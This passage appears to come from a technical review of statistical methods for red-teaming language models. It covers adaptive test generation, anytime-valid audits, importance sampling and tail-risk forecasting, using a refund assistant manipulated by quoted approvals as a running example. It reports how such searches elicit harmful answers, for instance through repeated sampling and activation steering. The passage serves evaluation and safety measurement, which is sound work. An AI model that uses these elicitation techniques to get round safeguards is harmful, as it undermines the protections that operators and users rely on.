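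A category can look safe by chance. If the assistant fails 20% of the tests in some category, it will pass ten tests in a row about 11% of the time. Thompson sampling would then give that category 2.5% of the tests, as with the review threat above. It would find the weakness eventually, but the budget might run out first.

The usual protection is an exploration minimum, a number of tests that every category gets regardless of early results. For weaknesses that cause failures as often as the quoted approvals, the 14 tests calculated earlier are enough, and ten categories would use 140 of the shop's 1,000 tests. For weaknesses that cause failures in 1% of tests, each category would need 299 tests to have the same 95% chance of showing a failure, and ten categories would need almost three times the whole budget. The shop therefore has to set the minimum according to which weaknesses it is willing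 to miss.

### How CART spends its tests

CART, which comes from Microsoft Research, combines Thompson sampling with a first pass over all categories. Each round has seven steps:

1. The program summarizes earlier results for each category of risk: how many tests, how many failures and how serious.
2. It chooses a category and a strategy, such as adding urgency or misleading context.
3. It looks for a related seed in a collection of stored cases.
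4. The generator writes a test and describes what a safe response would be.
5. The target answers, or acts using simulated tools.
6. The judge decides whether the target failed and rates the severity, how far the damage could spread, how reproducible the failure is and how confident it is in the verdict.
7. The program combines these ratings into a risk score, saves everything and updates its summary.

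In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues reserved every fourth test for a stored case and gave each category one test in the first pass. After that, the program chose categories by Thompson sampling. In 55% of the remaining rounds it had to use a strategy meant for investigating a weakness in depth, and in the others it could use any strategy.

The *weakness profile* lists the average risk score of each category, counting passes as zero. The profile reflects how serious the failures are, but the Thompson draw uses only the number of failures. A category with many trivial failures can therefore get more tests than one with a few serious ones. If the shop cared more about large refunds than small ones, it would have to change the rule for the draw.

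A separate diversity rule requires the generator to vary features such as the persona, language or format from test to test, and to record what it changed. The generator receives short descriptions of only the 12 latest tests and the five with the highest risk scores. This limit keeps its instructions short however long the run lasts, but an old pattern can return once the tests that used it drop off the list.

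The program also labels each test's source: a stored case sent unchanged, a stored case the generator adapted in a scheduled round, a stored case it used with another strategy, or no stored case. In one run of 41 tests with three benchmarks available as seeds, 37 tests used no stored case. Without the labels, a reader might have mistaken that run for a test on those benchmarks.

A run of 99 tests shows how quickly the budget can become concentrated on a few categories. The first 12 tests, one per category, found nothing. The 13th found a failure in which the target accepted an earlier falsehood and built on it. Of the remaining 87 tests, 58 went to the two weakest categories. Zhang and colleagues present this as the intended behaviour, and it did find more serious failures. But the other ten categories shared only 29 tests after the first pass, which gave them about four each in total. Four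 tests would miss a weakness with a 20% failure rate about 41% of the time.

### CART against static replay

Zhang and colleagues ran CART on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They took seeds from three collections: 76 cases based on security frameworks, 760 from benchmarks of harmful requests, and 3,254 involving agents with tools. As a baseline, they sent the stored prompts unchanged to the same models and used the same judge. They report that CART had a higher discovered failure rate for every model that had a baseline. On the harmful requests, CART's rate for GLM-5.2 was 15.07 percentage points higher. The gap was largest in the agent cases, where the unchanged prompts found almost no failures.

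The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting. Static replay uses no generator, so CART may have done better just because a strong language model rewrote the prompts. A run in which the same generator rewrote randomly chosen seeds, without access to earlier results, would separate the two explanations. The researchers suggest such a run for future work. They give no confidence intervals.

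CART didn't find more of every kind of weakness. On tests of whether Kimi K2.6 follows the right instructions, the average risk score was 0.17 with CART and 0.52 with static replay. The two sets of tests differed, so the gap may not be real, but it is a good reason to run the fixed tests as well.

A second experiment kept Kimi as the target and tried all 49 pairings of seven generators with seven judges. The choice of generator explained 73.9% of the variation in discovered failure rates. GPT-5.5 averaged 57.8% as generator, while the other six averaged between 12.7% and 25.8%. The choice of judge explained only 5.6%, but the remaining 20.5% depended on the pairing, as four of the results show:

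| Generator | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | 77.0% |

Replacing Claude with Gemini as judge halved the rate for one generator and nearly tripled it for the other. If Gemini were simply stricter, both rates would have risen. They probably moved in opposite directions because the judge's verdicts also determine what the generator tries next, so two judges can lead the same generator to different kinds of test. Some of the difference may be chance, because each pairing had only one run. Claude and Gemini each flagged 4.1% of Kimi's answers to the unchanged prompts, but that is only about three answers, too few to show how the judges would compare on harder cases.

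### Searching questions with known answers

Two other systems avoid much of the trouble with judges by using questions that have a correct answer, and they divide their budgets differently.

*ProbeLLM* builds a tree in which each new question grows out of an earlier one. It has two ways of adding a question. "Macro" asks for a topic unlike those already covered, and "Micro" changes a detail in an existing question to see whether the error recurs. The generator can search the web and run code to establish the right answer. To decide where to add the next question, the program compares the options $v$ below the current point $u$ by

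$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $\hat p(v)$ is the share of questions grown from $v$ that the target got wrong, $N$ counts the questions grown from each point, and $\beta$ sets the value of trying something new. If we apply this to the shop's three categories with $\beta = 1$, the gift card gets 1.24, the named employee 0.86 and the review threat 0.56, so the gift card gets the next test. With $\beta = 0.4$, the named employee narrowly wins. Thompson sampling has no such constant to set, which is one reason why Zhang and colleagues chose it.

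*ProbeLLM* tested 12 models, starting with questions from five benchmarks, and the models got 31% to 90% of its questions wrong. When the systems used the same generator, Llama-3.1-8B got 71% to 90% of *ProbeLLM*'s questions wrong, compared with 38% to 67% for an earlier system, AutoDetect, and 35% to 46% for PAIR. A test cost less than 10 cents on average.

The program then grouped the failures by both topic and kind of error. It found 10 groups for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 19 for Llama, while each model's errors on the original benchmarks formed 4. In each comparison, the two sets contained a similar number of grouped errors, so the extra groups don't come from having more errors. But the group counts don't measure how much Macro contributed. Its share of the tests varied from 27% to 82%, and the researchers found no consistent relation between that share and the error rate.

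*Stochastic error ascent*, which Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, commits much more heavily to known weaknesses. It searches 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia for facts that a model gets wrong:

1. The program picks 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories, and GPT-4o turns each into 25 questions, including rephrasings.
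2. If the target gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, that paragraph becomes a source.
3. The program finds the 50 paragraphs most similar in meaning to each source and picks 40 at random from everything it found. These become the next batch.
4. It drops any source whose descendants have an average error rate below 50%.

Twenty rounds use 20,000 questions. The pruning in step 4 frees budget from weaknesses that have stopped yielding errors. Without pruning, the error rate fell behind that of the full method after a few rounds. With random paragraphs in place of the similarity search, the error rate hardly rose. These comparisons are better evidence for adapting than CART's comparison with static replay, because the same model wrote the questions in every version.

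With 2,000 questions per model, Song and colleagues report an average error rate of 0.38, compared with 0.30 for AutoBencher, a system that builds hard benchmarks from Wikipedia topics. They also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, which invents its own tasks. That ratio is hard to interpret because it compares failed paragraphs with failed tasks.

After the first batch, though, every new question comes from a paragraph similar to an earlier error. If none of the 40 starting paragraphs leads towards a weakness, the search may never find it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the starting set. The shop could keep the similarity search and pruning but reserve a tenth of each batch for random messages.

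### Why not stop when the results settle?

If the goal is to find any failure, testing can stop once a person confirms one. A longer run could stop when the discovered failure rate levels off. Zhang and colleagues tracked this rate for the seven pairings with GPT-5.5 as the generator. It averaged 57.73% after 225 tests and 57.83% after 285, which they take as a sign that the estimate had stabilized.

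Those two numbers imply that about 58% of the last 60 tests failed. The flat curve therefore means the search was still finding failures as fast as before, but it doesn't show whether any were new. A count of distinct failures would be a better guide because it flattens when the search stops finding new kinds, although it can also flatten when the search is narrow.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of tests is fixed in advance, so its error rate can be higher if the shop runs it after every result and stops as soon as it gives a positive answer. Suppose the shop wants to reject the claim that no test has a failure probability above 1%. The significance test calculates a *p-value*, the probability of seeing at least this many failures if every test had exactly a 1% chance of failing. If the shop fixes the number of tests in advance and rejects the claim when the p-value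 is below 5%, it will wrongly reject a true claim at most 5% of the time.

That guarantee covers one look at the data. If the shop looks after every result, one failure in the first five tests is enough to reject the claim, and that alone happens 4.9% of the time when the true rate is 1%. Two failures in the first 35 tests are also enough, as are three in the first 82. Over 200 tests, the chance of a wrong rejection at some point is about 14%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that with unlimited looks, the chance approaches certainty. Adaptive runs make this mistake likely because someone looks at the results after every round.

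### Testing by betting

Zhou and colleagues use a method that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim being tested. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence that the claim is false.

Take the claim that no test has a failure probability above 1%. With a stake of 5, each result multiplies the shop's wealth by

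$$1+5\,(y-0.01)=\begin{cases}5.95 & \text{if the test fails } (y=1),\\ 0.95 & \text{if it passes } (y=0).\end{cases}$$

If the failure probability is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is $0.01\times 5.95+0.99\times 0.95=1$, so the bet is fair. If the probability is lower, the shop loses money on average. So if the claim is true, the shop's average wealth can't exceed 1, no matter when it stops. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, because otherwise the shop could stop there and average more than 1. This limit covers the whole run of tests, so the shop can check its wealth after every one.

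Two failures in 12 tests give

$$5.95^2\times 0.95^{10}\approx 21,$$

which is above 20, so the shop can reject the claim and stop. It pays for the freedom to look whenever it likes. Two failures would have to come within 13 tests to reach 20, while the ordinary test, run once, would accept two in 35.

Rejecting the claim means only that at least one of the tests had a failure probability above 1%. The assistant may still fail rarely in practice. For example, the generator may have written all 12 messages about named employees, and the result would be just as valid if only one customer in a million ever wrote such a message. Estimating a failure rate from the discoveries requires knowing how often customers send each kind of message.

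The calculation also assumes that the scorer is always correct. The earlier scorer flagged 5% of safe responses, so even a perfectly safe assistant would eventually fail this test, because false alarms alone would occur more than 1% of the time. The shop would have to raise the 1% to allow for them, or have a person confirm each failure before it counts.

If the shop wants to know which category is weak, it can keep a separate wealth for each. Ten categories give it ten chances of a false conclusion, so each category's wealth needs to reach 200 instead of 20. Three failures in four tests would be enough to reach 200, as would four failures in 39 tests.

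A long run of passes before the search finds a failure is a bigger problem. After 100 passes, the wealth is down to 0.006, and even four failures in a row wouldn't raise it to 20. Zhou and colleagues tried two solutions. The first is to divide the starting money among many possible starting times, so that some of it is still left when the failures begin. The second is to change the stake as results come in, which is allowed as long as the shop sets each stake before seeing the next result.

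### Two claims, one for each side

Zhou and colleagues test two opposing claims in the same run. The *model's null hypothesis* is that every sufficiently common group of inputs meets a minimum accuracy, so rejecting it means that the run has found a weak group. The *auditor's null hypothesis* is that the tester's strategy will home in on a group below that minimum within a budget of $m$ tests, so rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit. The run stops when the bet against either hypothesis reaches 20, but it may end without either bet getting there.

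The bet against the auditor's null can't start before test $m$. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance before then, because a strategy that has found nothing so far might still succeed later. After that, the number of tests needed depends on the required accuracy. Even with no further failures, the bet needs at least 19 passes to reach 20 times its starting stake if the required accuracy is 85%, since $(1/0.85)^{19}\approx 22$. It needs 299 passes if the required accuracy is 99%, which is still loose for a refund rule.

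A pass shows that the model is generally sound only if the strategy would eventually find any weak group that exists. The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions to test a simulated model that was weak in chemistry. Strategies fixed in advance often missed the weakness, so the model passed their audits. An adaptive strategy, which predicted the model's accuracy from the wording of each question, found the weakness much more often. A strategy given the location of the weakness in advance needed only 15 to 25 tests, so the short audits in the paper depend partly on good prior knowledge.

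The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its answers matched human labels 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the required 83%. The adaptive strategy wasn't given the categories but still tested the weaker ones more often (accuracy and testing frequency had a correlation of −0.84). In both experiments, the version that used an adjustable stake and spread its money over possible starting times detected weaknesses most often. A third experiment, with bird photographs and simulated errors, gave similar results.

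These weak groups each made up at least 5% of inputs, the smallest size Zhou and colleagues counted, but quoted approvals make up only 0.1% of the shop's messages. Even if the shop put every wrongful refund into one group containing 5% of its messages, the failure rate in that group would be only 0.4%. The assistant would therefore meet a standard of 99% accuracy in every such group, although it refunds one quoted approval in five. To catch this weakness, the shop would have to count groups as small as 0.1% of messages, but a language model that writes new messages can't establish how common a group is. As Zhou and colleagues note, a weakness found with generated inputs may belong to a group smaller than the chosen minimum.

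## Estimating how often the failures occur

To estimate a failure rate from an adaptive run, the shop has to correct for how much the search oversampled the messages that cause failures.

Suppose half of 1,000 tests quote a supposed approval, although only 0.1% of real messages do. Of those 500 tests, 100 end in a wrongful refund, and no other test fails. The discovered failure rate is 10%. But the run contained 500 times as many quoted approvals as 1,000 real messages would, so each failure should count as 1/500 of a failure, or 0.002. The corrected estimate is $100 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000 = 0.0002$, or two wrongful refunds in 10,000 messages.

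### Importance sampling

The 0.002 is the *importance weight*, the ratio of a message's operating probability $p(x)$ to its search probability $q(x)$, here $0.001/0.5$. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ in the formula for the failure rate:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[w(x)\,r(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

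The last expression is an average over the search distribution, so the shop can estimate it from the $n$ tests it ran, with $y_i=1$ if test $i$ failed and 0 if it passed:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,y_i.$$

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, state that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs, if $q(x)$ is above zero for every message that can both occur and cause a failure, which is the support condition given earlier. The shop doesn't know in advance which messages are harmless, so in practice $q(x)$ should be above zero for every message a customer might send.

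In the example, each test adds 0.002 to the sum with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. One test's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.0006, so the standard error is $0.0006/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 0.00002. Random testing would need about 555,000 messages to be as precise.

This estimate treats all quoted approvals alike. If the generator writes more convincing ones than customers do, 20% overstates the group's failure rate, and a single weight for the whole group can't correct that.

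### How a few large weights ruin the estimate

The other 500 tests were ordinary messages, which make up 99.9% of real messages. Each has a weight of $0.999/0.5$, or about 2, so one failure among them counts as much as 999 failures on quoted approvals. A single failure or false alarm among them would raise the estimate from 0.0002 to 0.0022.

If the assistant does fail on one ordinary message in 10,000, the true failure rate is about 0.0003. In 95% of runs with 500 ordinary messages, no such failure will occur and the estimate will be near 0.0002. In the other 5%, it will be 0.0022 or more. Individual estimates are therefore almost always too low or much too high, although their average over many runs is correct.

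The standard error doesn't account for failures the shop missed, because the shop calculates it from the failures it saw. The upper bound for a random sample with no failures is a better guide. With no failures in 500 ordinary messages, the shop can say with 95% confidence only that their failure rate is below about 0.6%, which is thirty times the whole estimate. The run therefore gives a good measurement of the damage from quoted approvals but a poor one of the rest.

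Long conversations make the weights much more uneven, because a conversation's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Suppose the search changes each step only mildly, so that the average squared weight per step is 1.25, where 1 would mean no change. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight of a conversation is about 9 after 10 steps and about 70,000 after 50. Most conversations then have weights near zero, and a few with large weights largely determine the estimate. Delecki and colleagues say that, in general, the variance grows roughly exponentially with the dimension of the problem unless the search distribution is well designed.

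If the assistant always reacted to a message in the same way, the best search distribution would be

$$q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,f(x)}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

The distribution $q^*$ draws only failures, each in proportion to its probability in operation. Every weight would equal $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single test would give the exact answer. But writing down $q^*$ requires knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$ already, so practical methods start from the operating distribution and move towards $q^*$ in stages.

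### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method picks the best search distribution from an adjustable family $q_\theta$. It looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes the cross-entropy

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q^*}\big[\log q_\theta(x)\big],$$

which means making the known failures as probable as possible under $q_\theta$. Delecki and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since fitting $q_\theta$ to the failures takes a sample of failures. The usual way around it is to begin with near misses:

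1. Draw a batch of tests from the current distribution. The first batch comes from the operating distribution.
2. Score the tests, and set a bar that only a small share of them reach.
3. Refit $\theta$ to the tests that reached the bar, counting each one by its importance weight.
4. Draw a new batch and raise the bar, until the bar is failure itself.
5. Draw a fresh sample from the final distribution and calculate the weighted estimate from it.

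Let $\theta$ be the share of tests that quote an approval. Suppose the assistant fills in at least half the refund form for 50% of messages that quote an approval and 1% of other messages. A first batch of 2,000 real messages contains about two that quote an approval. One of these gets the assistant to fill in at least half the form, as do about 20 other messages, so the new $\theta$ is 1/21, or about 5%. The second batch contains about 95 messages that quote an approval, and 19 of them lead to a wrongful refund. No other messages do, so the new $\theta$ is 100%. In the final sample, every test has a weight of 0.001 and 20% of the tests fail, so the estimated failure rate is 0.0002.

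That is the right answer only because the assistant has almost no other weakness. At 100%, the search never sends an ordinary message, so it would violate the support condition if ordinary messages could also cause failures. About 37% of the time, no quoted approval in the first batch reaches the threshold, so $\theta$ drops to zero and the method never tries one again.

The shop can prevent both by drawing part of every batch from the operating distribution. If a fifth of the tests come from it, $q(x)$ is at least a fifth of $p(x)$, so no weight can exceed 5.

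Delecki and colleagues' method is for systems that act in steps, such as a controller balancing a pendulum. It fits a search distribution that depends on the current state, and it replaces the sharp line between pass and fail with a smooth curve so that near failures can guide the fit. On four simulated systems, it was more accurate than random sampling and the older importance sampling methods they tried. However, the tester specifies the probability of every disturbance in those simulations, which isn't possible for the next sentence a customer writes to an AI model.

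### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. If $s(x)$ is a score and $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$ are rising levels, with failure at $L_K$, then

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\Pr(s\ge L_1)\times\Pr(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\dots\times\Pr(s\ge L_K\mid s\ge L_{K-1}).$$

A probability of 0.0002, for example, could be three factors of 0.1 and one of 0.2. A tester can measure each of those with a modest sample:

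1. Draw 1,000 messages from the operating distribution and score them.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 10% reach.
3. Discard the other 90%, and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 messages again.
4. Change each copy at random, several times over. Reject any change that takes the score below the current level. Accept the others with a probability that depends on how common the new message is compared with the old one.
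5. Set the next level and repeat until the level is failure, then multiply the shares that survived.

Without step 4, the 1,000 messages would be copies of the same 100. The acceptance rule also stops the population from drifting towards messages that customers hardly ever send, which happens when a language model just keeps rewriting the worst failures. If the changes work perfectly, the final estimate has a standard error of about 18%. The standard error was lower in the importance sampling example, at about 10% with 1,000 tests, but there the shop already knew which messages to send.

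The method needs a fine-grained score, such as the probability the assistant's model assigns to calling the refund tool, because the shop's grades of 0, 0.5 and 1 allow only two levels. Step 4 also requires knowing how common one message is relative to another. With text, changing a single word can make the score jump, so most changes may be rejected and the copies stay unchanged.

### When the rare thing is the input

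A failure can be rare for two reasons, and they require different sampling methods. The assistant may fail every time it receives a certain message that customers almost never send, in which case $p(x)$ is small in the formula $\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)$. Or it may receive an ordinary message every day and give a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, in which case $r(x)$ is small.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) extended the problem to language models by estimating how often a random input would make a model output one specified token (a word or part of a word). Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as those for pieces of Python code or Spanish text. The three models were small, with one, two and four layers, and always chose the most probable next token. The same input therefore always gave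 the same output, so an output was rare only because the inputs that produced it were rare.

They picked 256 tokens for each distribution and model, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured those probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method then got 65,536 model calls, too few in most cases for random sampling to produce the chosen token even once.

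Two of the methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of individual tokens that push the model towards the target. The other moved from one whole input to the next by changing a token at a time, using a procedure adapted from an existing attack on chat models. Wu and Hilton conclude that any method of searching for failures can be used to estimate how often they occur, as long as the tester can compute the importance weights.

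Their other approach fits a distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolates, so it doesn't need to find a failure. The better version splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. With $n$ inputs this gives $n^2$ artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

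Importance sampling performed best, with the token-by-token version better on the smaller models and the walk better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton still want something like extrapolation, because it can be easy to estimate the probability of an output even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but its probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

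Wu and Hilton ranked the methods after adjusting each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. They made the adjustment because their measure of error was undefined for an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison with a measure that accepts zeros. They found that the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, as one would expect when a few inputs carry nearly all the weight.

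They also added a splitting method that works on the model's internal state instead of its text. The score is how far the target token is ahead of or behind the best other token, and the final level is zero. Internal states vary continuously, so the method can take small steps and use gradients to keep its samples close to the states that typical inputs produce.

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. Extrapolation could do better if underestimates were penalized heavily, because its errors are mostly overestimates. A tester who worries more about missing a danger than raising a false alarm could reasonably prefer it.

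This setting is very different from the refund assistant. The splitting method samples from a distribution fitted to internal states. That distribution may be inaccurate in the tails, and the method can find states that no actual text produces. The true probabilities are also unreliable for very rare events, since 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event. Parulekar and Liu describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

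### When the rare thing is the answer

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep each input fixed and study how the answers vary. They sent 313 plainly harmful, undisguised requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The same change raised the figure from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

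A judge model labelled answers as harmful or safe, so false alarms can accumulate over repeated attempts, as with Best-of-N. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would get at least one false flag. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Some of the 74% may still be false alarms, because the judge comes from the same StrongREJECT project as the unreliable first filter in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

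Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling over answers. If $\pi(o\mid x)$ is the probability that the target gives answer $o$ to input $x$, $\tilde\pi$ is the same for a less safe model, and $h(o)$ is 1 for a harmful answer, then

$$r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(o\mid x)}{\tilde\pi(o\mid x)}\,h(o)\right].$$

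They make the less safe model from the target itself by *activation steering*. They average the target's internal activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. The model then refuses less often but otherwise writes much as before.

An answer's weight is the product of one factor per token, so it can become extreme, just as the weight of a long conversation can. To limit this, the steered model can write only the first few tokens and then hand over to the original target model, which makes every later factor exactly 1. The method can also mix the two models' probabilities at each step, so that every answer the target could give remains possible. The cross-entropy method uses a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the handover point and the mixture.

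The weighted estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed most when the behaviour was rarest. It requires the target model's weights and the probability of every token, so a company that only has API access to its model can't use it.

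An accurate estimate for one input can be far off for another, even if only the wording differs. When another model reworded 309 of the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst of 25 rewordings. The shop would therefore have to average $r(x)$ over many real messages to get a failure rate.

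### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

A shop that has tested 1,000 messages may want to know how bad the worst of next month's 100,000 will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this by extrapolation. They measure $r(x)$ for every test input, which they call its elicitation probability, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log r).$$

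Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above $\psi$ is approximately linear in $\psi$ when $\psi$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose the shop finds that the top message in 100 fails with probability 0.0001 and the top message in 1,000 with probability 0.001. Written as powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. On the straight line, every further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by 0.75 again:

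| Messages | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 0.02 |

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the maximum for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tested, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must often have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

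Measuring a probability of 0.0001 for a single message requires sampling tens of thousands of answers. Jones and colleagues avoided most of that sampling by using the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer, which is only a proxy for the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates instead. They forecast the worst risk among unseen inputs well, but they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each request between the test set and the forecast set, which made the task easier than forecasting for new requests.

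The forecast assumes that the tests and the later inputs come from the same distribution. The shop therefore can't use the highest scores from an adaptive run, because the search has already selected for extremes. Even with a random sample, the line describes only the kinds of message in that sample. Suppose one message in a thousand contains a quoted approval, and such messages fail 20% of the time. A sample of 1,000 messages may well include none of them, and the other messages may give no sign of the problem.

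### Finding failures and estimating their rate together

The self-driving car company Waymo wants a list of failures to repair and a failure rate for each new version of its software. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, by Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, describes one procedure that produces both by separating the search for failures from the final measurement of the failure rate.

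The search covered a fixed collection of 44,911 recorded stretches of driving. Simulating a recording 32 times gives its score, the time left before a collision. The threshold for a near accident is the score that 1% of the recordings fall below. A Gaussian process predicts the score from 12 numbers that describe the scene. The search starts with 20 random tests and adds two batches of 15, choosing the tests that should most reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate. These tend to be common scenes that are unlike any tested so far. Simulating a recording 5 times instead of 32 takes proportionally less computation, so the search can run more tests with the same total computation.

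The final measurement uses a sample of about 2,250 recordings, favouring those the model predicts to be dangerous, and weights the results. The weights are exact because the program sets the sampling probabilities itself. If the model is wrong about which scenes are dangerous, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

The final sample contained 51% of all the near accidents in the collection, compared with about 5% for random sampling and for importance sampling based on how difficult each scene had been for earlier software. The paper reports a variance 15 times smaller than that of random sampling and 6 times smaller than that of importance sampling. The 15-fold reduction looks too large. For 2,250 plain random draws and a 1% failure rate, the standard formula gives a variance about a third of what the paper reports for its random baseline. The difference probably arises because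 that baseline drew recordings according to random scores and then had to correct for them. Compared with plain random sampling, the reduction would be about fivefold.

The cross-entropy method did poorly in the same comparison. The tests it chose had short times to collision, but its final sample contained only about 10% of the near accidents because it had concentrated on some kinds of dangerous scenes and neglected others.

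The shop could copy this design by searching its log of last month's 100,000 messages instead of generating new ones. Every logged message has the same probability, so the weights are easy to calculate. But the log contains only about 100 quoted approvals and probably no garbled block, so the shop would still need a generator to find weaknesses that customers haven't yet encountered.

### When nobody can compute the weights

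AdaTest, Rainbow Teaming or CART could have produced a given message through any of thousands of chains of rewriting. To know $q(x)$, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all those chains. The probability that a customer would write exactly that message is also unknown. Weights made up after the run, for example by asking a language model how realistic each test looks, have no such guarantee.

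Testers can estimate the failure rate by running the assistant on a separate random sample of real messages and counting the failures. The adaptive run is still useful for finding examples to repair. The random sample has to be large, because a failure rate of 0.3% is still possible after 1,000 clean results, as calculated at the start.

The adaptive run can make that sample more efficient by showing where to look. Once it has found that quoted approvals cause trouble, the shop can use a simple filter and some reading to pick out every message in the log that quotes one, without testing the assistant. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 messages do, and the assistant wrongly refunds 20 of them when the shop replays them. Then this weakness contributes $0.001\times 0.2=0.0002$ to the failure rate. The shop has to measure the 20% on customers' messages, because the generator's messages were selected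 for causing failures. To estimate how often failures the search missed occur, the shop should replay a random sample of all the other messages and report that estimate separately, with its much wider margin of error.

### Comparing two models

Suppose quoted approvals cause the old assistant to issue two wrongful refunds in 10,000 real messages, and threats of a bad review cause the new one to issue the same number.

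| | Tests adapted to the old assistant | Tests adapted to the new assistant | Random customer messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant fails | 10% | 0% | 0.02% |
| New assistant fails | 0% | 10% | 0.02% |

A shop that reruns only last year's adaptive tests on the new assistant will conclude that the problem is gone, although those tests show only that the new assistant doesn't have the old weakness.

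Running a separate adaptive search on each assistant isn't a fair comparison either, because the two discovered failure rates come from different search distributions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates are comparable only if they are valid measurements of the same quantity. They distinguish attacks built on the model under test from attacks built on another model and transferred to it. The first two columns of the table mix these two kinds of attack.

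Importance weights solve this where the shop can compute them, because they make the two estimated failure rates comparable even if the searches went in different directions. Otherwise, the shop can give both assistants the same random sample of tests, or it can run a search on each with the same budget and give both assistants all the resulting tests. The pooled result is still not a failure rate, but neither assistant is tested only on cases designed for the other.

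Comparing success rates fairly also requires the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The new attack counted as a success if at least one of 392 answers was harmful, but the older one got only one answer. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In their own experiment on a smaller Llama 2 model, 83% of plain requests succeeded at least once when repeated 50 times at a setting that makes answers very random. Which of two models looks safer can also depend on the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after about 1,000 samples per request.

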